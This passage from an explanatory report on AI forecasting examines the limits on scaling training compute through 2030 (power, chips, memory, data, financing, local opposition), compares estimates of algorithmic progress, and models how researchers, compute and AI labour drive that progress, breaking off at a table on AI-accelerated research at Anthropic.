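| Chips | 10^29 to 5 × 10^30 FLOP | 20 to 400 million H100-equivalents available for training |
| Data | 6 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^32 FLOP | 400 trillion to 20 quadrillion tokens (word fragments, or the equivalent in images and video) |
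| Latency | 3 × 10^30 to 10^32 FLOP | Unavoidable delays as chips exchange results |

"Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?" concluded that a training run of about 2 × 10^29 FLOP, the size that growth of 4x a year would reach, would probably be feasible by 2030. It projected that electricity would be the tightest limit, followed by chips, and that latency would be much less restrictive.

The largest known training run is xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025, which used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP according to Epoch AI. If training compute grew by only 3x a year from there, the largest run would reach 2 × 10^29 FLOP by the end of 2030.

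### Electricity

The researchers expected the capacity of all US data centres to grow from about 40 GW to 90 GW by 2030. Ordinary computing would need 60 GW, which left 30 GW for AI. They guessed that the largest company would have a third of this and could use 80% of its share, about 8 GW, for one training run. A run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP would fit, since it would need 6 GW. But they assumed that training runs would triple in length to about seven months. If runs stayed at 100 days, the same number of FLOP would need about 13 GW.

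This forecast of supply was much too low. The researchers projected that US AI capacity would grow 47% a year from 3 GW at the end of 2023, reaching about 8 GW by mid-2026. By then, AI data centres worldwide used about 31 GW. If half of that was in the United States, as Epoch AI has assumed in later projections, the country had about twice as much as the 2024 forecast implied. Longterm Wiki reports that a later estimate by Epoch AI and EPRI puts the largest training run in 2030 at 4 to 16 GW.

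Developers have a strong incentive to find more power because it costs little compared with the chips. The 2024 study estimated that new gas plants and their fuel would add about 20% to the cost of H100s, and perhaps 40% by 2030. Companies can build gas and solar plants in under two years, but new plants in the United States wait about five years for a grid connection, and a transmission line takes about ten. Data centre owners can therefore save time by generating power on site.

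Forecasters still disagree about how much electricity will limit the build-out. In April 2025, Epoch AI projected that a leading AI supercomputer would cost $200 billion and need 9 GW of power by June 2030 (PYMNTS, *AI Supercomputers May Run Into Power Constraints by 2030*). Epoch expected developers to find the chips and capital more easily than the power. Amir (2026), in *Could data center growth halt by 2030?*, reports a similar view from the research firm Gartner. Evidence from 2026 points more strongly to a shortage of chips, at least for the next two years.

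### Advanced chips and memory

In an AI chip, logic silicon does the calculations, high-bandwidth memory (HBM) feeds it data, and advanced packaging joins the two. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes most of the logic and does most of the packaging. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make the memory.

In 2024, Epoch AI's researchers expected packaging and memory to limit AI chip production, which they thought would grow 30% to 100% a year. Logic chips seemed plentiful, because Nvidia's H100s needed only about 5% of TSMC's capacity for that type of silicon.

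Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) describes a packaging shortage that eased during 2025 as TSMC expanded, followed by a memory shortage that is likely to last through 2027. According to Epoch AI, the four largest designers of AI chips used over 90% of the world's supply of both packaging and high-bandwidth memory in 2025, but only about 12% of its advanced logic. They could get more logic by outbidding phone makers.

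Soon there will be little chipmaking capacity left to win by outbidding other buyers. In 2026, the main families of AI chips are all moving to TSMC's 3-nanometre process. In *The Great AI Silicon Shortage*, published by SemiAnalysis, Chiam, Xie and Wang (2026) estimate that AI will take just under 60% of that process's output in 2026 and 86% in 2027. They expect TSMC to fall short of demand for two years because it must build more cleanrooms, the dust-free halls that house chipmaking machines, before it can install more machines. TSMC could make about 700,000 more of Nvidia's Rubin chips by diverting a quarter of 2026's smartphone wafers (the silicon discs on which it makes chips) to AI, but only if there were enough memory for them.

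Memory makers are short of cleanroom space too. They stopped building factories in 2023, when they were losing money. Upcurious' *Which AI Bottleneck Matters Most Right Now?* reports that Micron's new Idaho plant will not produce its first wafers until mid-2027. Demand for memory is rising faster than the number of AI chips because each generation of chip uses more memory. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) also needs about three times as much wafer area per bit as ordinary memory. By late 2025, HBM made up about two thirds of the cost of an AI chip's components.

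Chip designers cannot easily solve this by paying more for HBM. Ordinary memory has become so expensive that suppliers earn about as much from it as from HBM, so they have less reason to switch production. Weaker sales of consumer devices help only a little. Chiam and colleagues calculate that a 10% fall in device shipments would free about 3% of memory supply. They expect shipments to fall 10% to 15% in 2026, and believe memory makers have already planned for this.

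Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues forecast that companies will open 50 GW of data centres in 2027. Upcurious estimates that a gigawatt of Rubin chips needs about 55,000 wafers of 3-nanometre logic, so filling all 50 GW with them would take about 2.75 million wafers. Smartphone makers need 437,000 of these wafers in 2026, and phones and ordinary processors together account for about 40% of output, so total output that year must be at least about 1.1 million. TSMC is expanding, and chips from older processes and ordinary servers will fill part of the new space, but some buildings may still have to wait for chips. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues also suggest that memory and logic could become the main constraint in 2027 and 2028.

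### Training data

The largest known training datasets in 2024 held about 15 trillion tokens, while the public web held about 500 trillion, roughly 30 times as many. If developers also made their models 30 times larger, training would take about 900 times as much compute, or up to 8 × 10^28 FLOP, which is less than the 2 × 10^29 FLOP that the trend implies for 2030. If datasets keep growing about 2.5x a year, they will reach 500 trillion tokens around 2028.

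Images and video could roughly triple the supply of training data, though nobody knows how much they improve a model's reasoning. Developers can also have AI models generate data, which works best in fields such as mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the results. Epoch AI estimated that generating all of a run's data this way would take about as much compute as the run itself. If the data were good enough, a shortage of web data would therefore double the compute needed for a given model. Growth would continue, and at 5x a year the doubling would delay the trend by about five months. But in 2024 nobody had shown that the method worked at full scale, and Epoch AI's range for the data limit was the widest of the four.

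### Borrowing

The largest cloud companies used to pay for most of their data centres out of earnings. Epoch AI compared capital spending at Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle with the cash from their operations. Since 2023, spending has grown about 70% a year and cash about 23%. If these trends continue, spending would overtake cash around the third quarter of 2026, although Microsoft would not reach that point until 2028. Amazon had $1.2 billion of operating cash left after capital spending in the year to March 2026, down from about $26 billion a year earlier (The Next Web, 2026).

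All five companies are still profitable and can raise money elsewhere. Alphabet, for example, raised $85 billion by selling shares, according to The Decoder's *Hyperscalers may soon be unable to fund their AI buildout*. But the build-out now depends more on outside investors, who may become less willing to fund it.

In July 2026, the Bank of England warned that AI was increasing the risks to the UK financial system. According to Radio Royal's *Financial stability at risk from artificial intelligence, Bank of England says*, the threats it named included a possible stock market bubble and AI companies' increasingly complex and opaque debt. The Bank was also unsure when AI would raise productivity, by how much, and whether companies would make money from it.

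Anthropic's deals show how complex this debt can be and how it can concentrate risk. Investors agreed to lend $34.5 billion for over a gigawatt of Google's TPU systems, which Anthropic will lease for five years. Broadcom, which supplies the systems, promised to cover losses on $30 billion of the debt. If Anthropic stopped paying, Broadcom could lose a major customer and owe up to $29 billion at the same time. Google gives similar support to the data centres where Anthropic will use the chips.

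Epoch AI is more optimistic about the same deals and concludes that financing is unlikely to be the immediate limit on the leading developers. Investors lent $4.5 billion without Broadcom's protection, at 8.5% interest compared with 5.75% for most of the protected debt, so they were evidently willing to take some risk on Anthropic directly. Broadcom and its financial partners plan to support more than 20 GW of similar projects by 2028. At the price of the first deal, the chips alone would cost close to $700 billion. The Information, by contrast, calls capital the primary bottleneck, citing Huang's estimate that a gigawatt can cost as much as $50 billion.

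Demand currently supports a continued build-out. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) estimates that the number of tokens the world's chips can generate is growing 3x to 4x a year, while demand for them is growing about 10x. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) reports that Anthropic's customers faced usage limits and outages because the company lacked capacity. But developers have to order capacity before they know how much they will sell. If revenue fell short of expectations, lenders could withdraw much faster than a factory shortage could develop, and a smooth growth curve cannot represent that risk.

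### Local opposition

In November 2026, several US communities voted against data centres in local ballots. Opponents commonly object to higher electricity bills, water use and air pollution.

These votes are unlikely to have much effect in 2027, because most sites due to open then are well under way. A gigawatt-scale site takes about two years to build, so blocking new projects now would mainly reduce the capacity that opens from late 2028. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues argued in October, before the votes, that moratoriums on construction matter less than people think, because developers can often move to another county or country. Moving will be harder if most communities that vote on data centres reject them.

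### How a shortage becomes a growth rate

On present evidence, memory and 3-nanometre logic chips are the first constraints on the build-out. Both are already scarce, new factories take years to build, and buyers have claimed most of the spare supply. Electricity and local opposition are more likely to matter from 2028 onwards. It is unclear when finance might become a constraint, because that depends on investors' confidence.

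Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* argues that the main trends can continue until 2030. It lists investor sentiment, regulation and limited supplies of chips or energy among the most likely reasons for a slowdown. Sales of computing power are still growing about 2.5x a year despite chip shortages, so the shortages do not rule out the trends continuing until then.

Forecasters usually assume that compute will grow at its recent rate for a few years and then more slowly, rather than modelling each shortage separately. Epoch AI's lead-time calculation produces this slowdown by adding time to each tenfold increase in compute. Another method is to ask which sources of growth will run out. A leading developer's compute has grown about 4x a year because its share of the world's chips, the industry's spending and performance per dollar have all risen.

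| What is still rising | Calculation | Growth in the developer's compute | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the world's chips, spending, and performance per dollar | 1.6 × 1.7 × 1.49 | About 4x a year | 6 months |
| Spending and performance per dollar | 1.7 × 1.49 | About 2.5x a year | 9 months |
| Performance per dollar only | 1.49 | About 1.5x a year | 21 months |

Growth falls from 4x to 2.5x once the leading developers use most of the world's chips, probably around the end of the decade. This happens sooner if shortages limit total chip production. Training runs could keep growing faster for another year or two if developers gave them a larger share of compute.

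The timing of the fall towards 1.5x depends on how long investment can grow faster than the economy. If spending grew by 70% a year, it would rise from $1 trillion in 2027 to $4.9 trillion in 2030, or about 15% of today's US GDP. If spending stopped growing in 2029 instead of 2031, chips bought in 2031 would provide only about a third as much computing power.

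## How fast do algorithms improve, and how can anyone tell?

Growth in training compute explains only part of AI's improvement, and forecasters attribute the rest to algorithmic efficiency. They can rarely observe this efficiency directly, so they measure how much AI has improved, subtract the improvement they would expect from the extra compute, and call the remainder algorithmic progress. Economists estimate technological progress in a similar way, as the growth in output that extra labour and capital don't explain. The remainder also includes any errors in the other figures and the effects of anything that wasn't measured separately. Published central estimates of algorithmic progress range from about 2x to more than 20x a year.

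### Separating algorithms from compute

The usual equation is:

capability = k × (log₂ of training compute + log₂ of algorithmic efficiency)

Each doubling of training compute adds k points of capability, and so does each doubling of algorithmic efficiency.

Suppose the best models gain 9 points a year on some scale and their training compute grows 4x a year, or two doublings. The estimate of algorithmic progress then depends entirely on k.

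| Points per doubling (k) | Yearly gain from compute | Yearly gain left for algorithms | Algorithmic progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 3 points | 6 points, or 4 doublings | 16x a year |
| 2 | 4 points | 5 points, or 2.5 doublings | 5.7x a year |
| 3 | 6 points | 3 points, or 1 doubling | 2x a year |
| 4.5 | 9 points | None | None |

The record of the best models is not enough to tell which row is right. If the leading models of 2022, 2023 and 2024 used 1, 4 and 16 units of compute and scored 100, 109 and 118, every row would fit these figures perfectly. Compute quadrupled each year, so its effect on the scores can't be separated from the effect of the date.

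To choose between the rows, a forecaster needs a model that departs from the pattern. Suppose the developer of 2024's best model also trained a smaller one with the same methods and a quarter of the compute. If the smaller model scores 112, two doublings of compute add 6 points, so k is 3 and algorithms improved 2x a year. If it scores 115, only three points higher, k is 1.5 and the estimate rises eightfold, to 16x a year.

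### The main estimates

The standard early estimate comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), by Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues. According to EA Crux Project's *Algorithms (AI Capabilities)*, the estimate uses more than 200 evaluations of language models from 2012 to 2023, on benchmarks that test how well a model predicts text. The compute needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months (95% confidence interval 5 to 14 months), so efficiency grew 2.8x a year (1.8x to 5.3x).

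That interval was probably too narrow. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026), Anson Ho gives a range of 1.5x to 64x for the same study, based on updated data. The study's statistical model also assumed that all developers had equally good algorithms at any given time. Parker Whitfill objected that this assumption could bias the result in either direction and that true growth might be as much as nine times slower, an objection Ho calls potentially devastating.

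*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* estimated how much capability extra compute adds by comparing models within a family, meaning models of different sizes that a developer trained with the same algorithms and data. There was enough data for three of Meta's families, with four models in each. On the paper's capability scale, where GPT-4 scores 1.60 and GPT-5 scores 2.65, each doubling of compute added about 0.12 units on average. The leading models improved by about 0.30 units a year more than their compute could explain. Gaining that much from compute alone would take roughly two and a half doublings, so algorithmic efficiency grew about 6x a year.

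The estimated rate of algorithmic progress depends heavily on the model family used to measure it. The estimate is 4x a year from the LLaMA 2 models and 20x a year from the LLaMA 3.1 models. Across all three families, the confidence intervals run from 1x to 50x. The researchers were suspicious of the LLaMA 3.1 result but had no strong reason to exclude it.

They also tried fitting the equation to all models with known compute. When they estimated k without accounting for release dates, they found algorithmic progress of about 3x a year. This is likely too low because, as in the invented example, newer models had both more compute and better algorithms, and the method attributes the gains from both to compute. When they included release dates, the estimate rose to 20x a year.

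The researchers also checked their estimate with a method that does not require a value for k. They took a narrow band of capability, found the first model to reach it, and tracked how much less compute later models in the band needed. Across ten bands, the compute requirement fell by a factor of between 2 and 400 a year, with a median of about 10.

They consider this check less reliable than their main method, because each band contained only 6 to 12 models. Comparing just two releases can be very misleading. For example, GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4 and performed similarly with about a fifth of the training compute. Extrapolated over a year, that would be a 5^12-fold improvement, or about 240 million times.

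Whitfill and colleagues measure capability by METR's time horizon instead of a benchmark index. Using the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families, they estimate that ten times the training compute makes the horizon about 2.8x longer. The horizon doubled every seven months, or grew about 3.3x a year, which required effective compute to grow nearly 14x a year. Training compute grew about 3.9x a year, so they attribute the remaining factor of about 3.5x a year to algorithms, with a 95% confidence interval of about 2x to 37x.

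Their work may also explain part of the odd LLaMA 3.1 result. Meta trained all sizes of that family on the same text, so the larger models had too little data for their size. This makes extra compute look less useful than it would be if data had grown with model size, and so overstates the contribution of algorithms. Whitfill and colleagues correct for this.

Some other estimates are close to 3x a year. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) cites a guess of about 4x a year from Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. It also cites a study that took the falling price of using open models, removed the part of the decline due to cheaper hardware, and found about 3x a year. That study measures the cost of running models rather than training them, so its agreement with the other estimates is weaker support than it seems.

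### Leading models and cheap copies

Estimates are much higher when they track the models that reach a given capability with the least training compute, instead of the most capable models. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (Machine Intelligence Research Institute, 2025) does this for models from 2023 to 2025. For each level of capability, it fits a line through the models that reached that level with less training compute than any before them, which gives 16x to 60x a year. Epoch AI reports that one capability level gave 30,000x, and that the author's overall guess is 20x.

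| Source | Data | Method | Growth per year | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues | Text prediction, 2012–2023 | Statistical model | 2.8x | 1.5x to 64x on updated data |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | Benchmarks, from 2023 | Comparison within three model families | 6x | 1x to 50x |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | Benchmarks, from 2023 | Regression on compute and release date | 20x | 7x to 40x |
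| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | Benchmarks, from 2023 | Later models that match earlier ones | 10x | 2x to 400x |
| Whitfill and colleagues | Time horizon | Comparison within two model families | 3.5x | 2x to 37x |
| MIRI | Benchmarks, 2023–2025 | Cheapest model at each capability level | 16x to 60x | |

MIRI's figures measure how quickly it becomes cheaper to reproduce something that AI can already do. They help predict when smaller developers will match today's best models, but they are a poor guide to how fast the best models improve. For example, a developer can often make a cheap model by training it on the output of a more capable one, but this doesn't help anyone build the more capable model.

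Comparisons within model families are the most suitable for forecasting the leading models, because they directly address the problem of separating the effects of algorithms from those of compute. Their central estimates are 3.5x and 6x a year. These estimates are not fully independent, because both rely on Llama 3.1, and together they cover only four families.

### Gains that grow with scale

All these estimates assume that a better algorithm saves the same proportion of compute in a small training run as in a large one. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tested this by taking a small, modern transformer, the type of neural network behind almost all current language models, and replacing its components with older versions. Most of the newer components cut compute by less than 2x. The savings also overlapped, so the measured total gain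 since the LSTM, the main design for language models before the transformer, was only 7.9x, compared with the 21.7x predicted by multiplying the separate gains.

Adding published estimates for other innovations, such as better data, still gave a total gain of less than 100x, whereas Ho and colleagues had estimated about 22,000x from 2012 to 2023.

Gundlach and colleagues then trained transformers and LSTMs in a range of sizes. An LSTM needed 7.9x as much compute as a transformer to reach a modest level of performance, and 29x as much to reach a higher level. From fitted curves, they estimate that the transformer's advantage was about 77x for the training runs of 2017. They extrapolate that even an early version of the transformer would have a 352x advantage at about 10^22 FLOP, the compute used to train a typical notable model in 2023.

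The transformer's advantage grows with compute because the two designs follow different power laws, and the transformer's loss falls faster. If both losses fell at the same rate, their curves would be parallel on a logarithmic graph, and the better design would always save the same proportion of compute.

A change in how developers divide compute between model size and data also brings larger gains at larger scales. In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues recommended using most additional compute to train larger models. Hoffmann and colleagues showed in 2022 that model size and data should grow in equal proportion. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that this correction brought a 3.7x gain at 2023 scales, assuming developers had been following the 2020 advice.

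Multiplying these two gains by 2.6x for everything else gives a total of about 3,360x, or 2.1x a year from 2012 to 2023. The two scale-dependent changes account for 88% of this total on a logarithmic scale. For small training runs of about 10^16 FLOP, the total gain over the same period might be only 20x, less than the improvement in hardware.

This makes the rate of algorithmic progress depend on what forecasters compare new models with. Suppose a developer invents nothing new and uses the same modern recipe every year, increasing only the compute, at the historical rate of 4.1x a year. The recipe's efficiency appears to grow 63% a year compared with an LSTM, because the LSTM falls further behind as scale increases. If forecasters compare it with an ordinary transformer instead, its advantage stays at 2x, so they measure no growth.

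The transformer's advantage probably grows with scale, but how large it is at 2023 scales is much less certain. Epoch AI points out that the LSTM experiments used less than 10^17 FLOP, so the extrapolation covers about five orders of magnitude. Over that range, a small error in the slope would produce a large error in the estimate. Researchers have also spent years learning how to train large transformers well and have done little comparable work on LSTMs, so a better-tuned LSTM might narrow the gap. However, the estimate of 77x for 2017 is fairly close to the 60x that Ho and colleagues attribute to the same change.

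Newer innovations may depend less on scale. *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* (Gundlach, 2026) studied a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed level of performance as fast as possible. The winning methods helped models with 124 million parameters only slightly more than models with 1.5 billion. Strong dependence on scale may therefore come from a few rare changes rather than from algorithmic progress in general.

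### If compute stops growing

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) concludes from these experiments that the usual equation has the wrong mathematical form. The simplest version of that equation is C = A × T, where C is an index of capability, A is algorithmic efficiency and T is training compute. It implies that better algorithms can raise capability without limit even if compute stops growing.

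As an extreme alternative, they propose C = min(A, T) × T, where min(A, T) is the smaller of the two. Suppose T is 100. Raising A from 50 to 100 doubles capability from 5,000 to 10,000. Raising A further to 1,000 leaves capability at 10,000, because there is too little compute for the better algorithms to use. If T then doubles to 200, capability quadruples to 40,000.

Both equations could fit a period in which compute and algorithms grew together, but they make very different predictions if compute stalls. Under the first, algorithmic progress continues to raise capability at its own rate. Under the second, capability stops rising once algorithms have outgrown the available compute, even if AI takes over the research and produces much better algorithms.

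The real relationship is probably somewhere in between. Gundlach and colleagues' figures give a rough idea of how much of the measured progress depends on growing compute. If the recipe stays the same and compute grows 4.1x a year, measured efficiency compared with an LSTM grows 1.63x a year. If the same relationship holds at slower rates, efficiency would grow about 1.37x a year when compute grows 2.5x, and about 1.15x when compute grows 1.5x. If compute stopped growing, further progress would have to come from new inventions.

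A compute shortage could also make new algorithms harder to find. Some algorithms look unremarkable in small experiments and prove useful only in large ones, so researchers without enough compute may discard them. How much research depends on compute for experiments is a separate question from how useful the finished algorithms are at a given scale.

Cunningham and colleagues also give a reason to expect a smaller slowdown. Developers may have found algorithms that work best at large scale because they expected to use more compute every year. Under a lasting compute limit, they would have an incentive to look for algorithms that make better use of small training runs, as university laboratories already do to some extent. Economists call this directed technical change. The historical record cannot show how well it would work, because leading developers have never had to do research under such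 a limit for long.

### Better data

The remainder includes any improvement in training data that makes a model better without using more compute. Millidge (2025) argues in *Most algorithmic progress is data progress* that such improvements make up most of the remainder, so the term "algorithmic progress" is misleading. Developers used to train on barely filtered web pages. They now select and rewrite text, generate their own, and pay for material that targets particular skills. Epoch AI notes that Surge AI, which supplies training data, had more than $1 billion in revenue.

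Two efforts from 2026 try to separate the effect of data from other improvements. Gundlach uses the training contest, which holds the data and model size fixed. Compared with a GPT-2-style model from 2019, the winners' algorithms had improved roughly 30x by 2026, or about 1.6x a year. Almost all of the gain came from needing fewer operations rather than from running the chips more efficiently. Better use of data would multiply the gain by about 10, raising the total to 300x and the yearly rate to 2.2x.

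But much of that 10x may not reflect better text. OpenAI probably trained GPT-2 on the same documents many times, and later developers matched it with far fewer tokens partly by avoiding that repetition. Gundlach guesses that better text alone, for a dataset of fixed size, accounted for 2x to 4x. The comparison also uses a single benchmark, which the newer dataset may happen to suit.

*Pretraining progress is mostly data* (Patel and Han, 2026) compares improvements in models from GPT-2 to OLMo-2 with improvements in public datasets from 2019 to 2025. The earliest dataset held about 9 billion tokens from web pages that Reddit users had recommended. The latest contains text that a trained model selected as useful from the whole internet. Taken at face value, the result implies that better data engineering accounts for most progress from 2019 to 2024, although Patel and Han call this interpretation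 naive.

These findings conflict less than they seem to, because good data helps more on some tests than on others. Gundlach thinks data is more likely to account for most of the gains on specialised benchmarks, such as advanced mathematics, than on general text prediction. The source of the gains matters to forecasters because a shortage of new data, or of money to produce it, could slow "algorithmic" progress even if researchers' ideas kept improving.

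### Distillation, later training and thinking time

In distillation, a developer trains a small model to imitate a larger one. An early example, DistilBERT, kept 97% of the larger model's performance with about 3% of its training compute, according to Epoch AI. This is an efficiency gain of more than 30x only if one ignores the compute that went into the larger model. Training on data that another model generated causes the same problem.

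*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* excludes models known to be distilled. Including them lowers its central estimate only from 6x to 5x a year, so known distillation does not explain the fast growth among leading models. However, developers often do not disclose whether they used distillation. It probably inflates catch-up estimates such as MIRI's more than this one, because those are deliberately based on the models with the least training compute.

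The estimates handle post-training badly. Post-training follows pretraining, the initial stage in which a model learns to predict text. It includes reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards for success. Ho and colleagues' estimate of 2.8x covers only pretraining. The later estimates measure capability by benchmark scores or time horizons, which include the benefits of post-training, but developers rarely disclose how much compute post-training takes. If the compute figures omit some of that compute, part of the apparent algorithmic progress comes from additional compute.

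Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, add a further complication because their gains come partly from new training methods and partly from extra inference compute. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* summarises a 2025 analysis that found they were as large an improvement as the transformer on some benchmarks. Early reasoning models improved results on science and mathematics tests by about as much as 10x more pretraining compute would.

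The usual equation has no term for inference compute, so it counts this entire gain as algorithmic efficiency. Yet the developer has to pay for the thinking time with every question, so a forecast that treats the gain as free effective compute will be too optimistic if inference compute is scarce. A forecaster who extrapolates the jump could also be misled, because developers can keep improving reasoning but cannot introduce it a second time.

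### Which figure to use

Epoch AI's 2026 review makes the most direct attempt to include post-training. Ho's best guess for all of training is 10x a year, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between 2x and 50x. This is a judgement based on existing studies, not a new measurement.

Ho also gives a reason to doubt that inventions alone could produce such a high rate. DeepSeek-V3, a leading Chinese model released at the end of 2024, came almost six years after GPT-2. If efficiency had improved 10x a year, DeepSeek-V3 would be nearly a million times as efficient as GPT-2, but their designs don't differ enough to make this plausible. Ho suggests that better data and scale-dependent gains make up much of the difference. Data is the better explanation for progress in 2025, when capabilities rose without much growth in training compute.

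Cunningham and colleagues use 3x a year in their calculations, although they also list the 10x estimate. Over three years, the two rates produce results that differ by a factor of 37, so the choice matters a great deal to any forecast that treats algorithms and compute as separate inputs. As long as compute keeps growing about 4x a year, any rate from 3x to 10x is defensible for leading models. A forecast in which compute growth slows needs a lower rate, because some of the past gains came from scale.

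Better measurements would require information that only AI developers have. Cunningham and colleagues ask developers to publish the training compute of models released since 2024, including post-training. They also want efficiency measurements at several scales, which would show directly how much of the progress would remain if compute stopped growing.

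## What drives algorithmic progress: researchers or computing power?

To predict how fast algorithms will improve if chips run short, or if AI takes over much of the research, forecasters need an equation that relates progress to the work that produces it, because estimates of past progress alone aren't enough. Most use a version of the idea production function, which the economist Charles Jones published in 1995 to explain how research drives economic growth.

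### How research becomes progress

A common form of the equation is:

dA/dt = θ × A^(1−β) × R^λ

- A is algorithmic efficiency, and dA/dt is the speed at which it rises.
- R is the research input, meaning researchers and the compute for their experiments.
- λ measures how much extra research helps at any one time. If λ is 1, twice the research brings twice the progress. If λ is 0.6, it brings only 1.5x, because people who work in parallel duplicate some of each other's work.
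- β measures how much harder new ideas become to find. If β is 0.5, the same amount of research produces half the growth rate once efficiency has risen fourfold.
- θ is a constant that sets the units.

Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate of efficiency, θ × R^λ / A^β. This rate stays constant only if R^λ rises exactly as fast as A^β. On a logarithmic scale, R^λ grows at λ times the growth rate of R, and A^β grows at β times the growth rate of A. Setting the two equal gives the long-run result:

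growth rate of A = (λ/β) × growth rate of R

Cunningham and colleagues estimate that research input and algorithmic efficiency have both grown about 3x a year, which makes λ/β about 1. If research input then grew at half that rate, or 1.73x a year, algorithmic progress would eventually slow to 1.73x a year too. The estimate of λ/β is very rough, and would be about 2 if efficiency had instead grown 10x a year.

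A one-time increase in research input speeds up progress only temporarily. If a company doubles its research input relative to the previous trend, and input then grows at the same rate as before, progress speeds up at first but gradually returns to its old rate because the company uses up the easier ideas sooner. Efficiency ends up 2^(λ/β) times higher than it would have been, or twice as high if λ/β is 1. For progress to stay faster, research input has to grow faster too.

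### Combining researchers and experiments

The equation still has to combine labour, L, and experiment compute, K, into a single research input, R. The simplest way is the Cobb-Douglas form, R = L^α × K^(1−α), where α is the weight on labour. With equal weights, quadrupling labour alone always doubles the research input, even if the company already has far more researchers than its chips can support.

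The constant elasticity of substitution (CES) form allows for bottlenecks:

R = [α × L^ρ + (1−α) × K^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = 1 − 1/σ

The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily one input can replace the other. Cobb-Douglas is the special case where σ is 1. If σ is above 1, the inputs are substitutes, and enough labour can make up for any shortage of compute. If σ is below 1, they are complements, and the scarcer input limits total output. If σ is 0, they work only in fixed proportions.

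The following table starts with one unit each of labour and compute, weighted equally, and then increases only labour. If λ is 1, the results are also the immediate speed-up in algorithmic progress.

| Form | σ | Research input with 100x labour | With 1,000,000x labour | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed proportions | 0 | 1x | 1x | 1x |
| CES, strong complements | 0.5 | 2x | 2x | 2x |
| CES, mild complements | 0.83 | 6x | 24x | 32x |
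| Cobb-Douglas | 1 | 10x | 1,000x | None |
| CES, substitutes | 2 | 30x | About 250,000x | None |

The mild case uses ρ = −0.2, a value considered in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* by the research organisation Forethought. Forethought calculates that, at this value, unlimited AI labour would speed up progress about 30x. The mild case gives results fairly close to Cobb-Douglas with 100x labour, but the two differ by a factor of about 40 with a million times as much. Small changes in staffing are therefore weak evidence of what happens when AI supplies most of the labour.

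The limit also depends on the starting mix of labour and compute. Suppose the two were in balance some years ago, and compute has since grown 100x but labour only 10x. Labour would now be the scarcer input, and in the mild case the limit would be about 115x today's pace instead of 32x. A forecaster who assumes the two are in balance today could badly underestimate how much extra labour would speed up progress.

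### What company spending reveals

In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to estimate σ from the choices of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek. Between 2014 and 2024, computing became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages. A company that can easily replace researchers with compute should respond by buying far more compute per employee, whereas one that needs them in fixed proportions should keep the same ratio.

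They had 27 observations, each covering one company in one year, and fitted this equation:

ln(K/L) = σ × ln(wage / price of compute) + a constant for each company

The estimated elasticity of substitution (σ) was 2.58, which makes labour and compute strong substitutes. When wages doubled relative to the price of compute, companies used about six times as much research compute per employee.

But researchers may need to test an idea on a model nearly as large as the best ones to learn whether it works at that scale. Progress then depends on how many such experiments a company can afford, and their price has risen faster than wages because the largest models have grown so much. Companies still spent a growing share of their money on compute, as expected if they could not do without these experiments. When Whitfill and Wu accounted for this by adding training compute to the equation, σ fell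 to −0.10. A negative value is impossible in theory, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, adding researchers would not speed up progress unless companies also ran more large experiments.

So the same data support opposite conclusions, depending on whether experiments have to grow with the largest models. Whitfill and Wu note that the first version has better data. But if that version were correct, adding training compute should not have changed the result so much.

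Neither estimate is strong evidence, because the data on research compute are the weakest. Whitfill and Wu relied on a report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training in 2024, and applied that ratio to every company and year. Epoch AI's figures for the same year suggest that final training runs took only about a tenth of OpenAI's research and development compute. An error in the ratio would not matter if the true ratio had stayed constant, but nobody knows whether it did. Using a fixed ratio also puts training compute on both sides of the second equation, which helps explain why that equation fits the data so closely.

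The headcounts include staff who do no research, and many of the wage figures come from job advertisements and salary websites. The equations also treat all labour as equally skilled. Companies' past hiring provides little evidence about AI researchers that think faster or choose better experiments than people do.

Interviews give mixed evidence too. In Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?*, most of the AI researchers interviewed said the main constraint was the time experiments take to run. One said that experiments were already waiting for compute. But researchers asked by the AI 2027 team expected to progress only 40% more slowly with a tenth of the compute. In a Cobb-Douglas model, that answer gives compute a weight of about 0.2.

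Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, call the spending estimates inconclusive. They propose that AI companies randomly assign different amounts of labour and compute to research teams. A cheaper option is to ask managers how much more they would achieve with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

### How much labour would it take to double AI progress?

The same equations can also be used in reverse, to estimate how much labour would explain an observed acceleration. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (November 2026) found that the company's AI capabilities had been improving about twice as fast as a year earlier, mostly because of AI. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, calculates what this implies for Anthropic's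 researchers.

| Step | Increase over the old trend | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Overall progress speeds up | 2x | The measurement is right, and better software caused the change |
| Algorithmic efficiency has to grow faster | 2x to 3x | Training compute keeps growing at its old rate |
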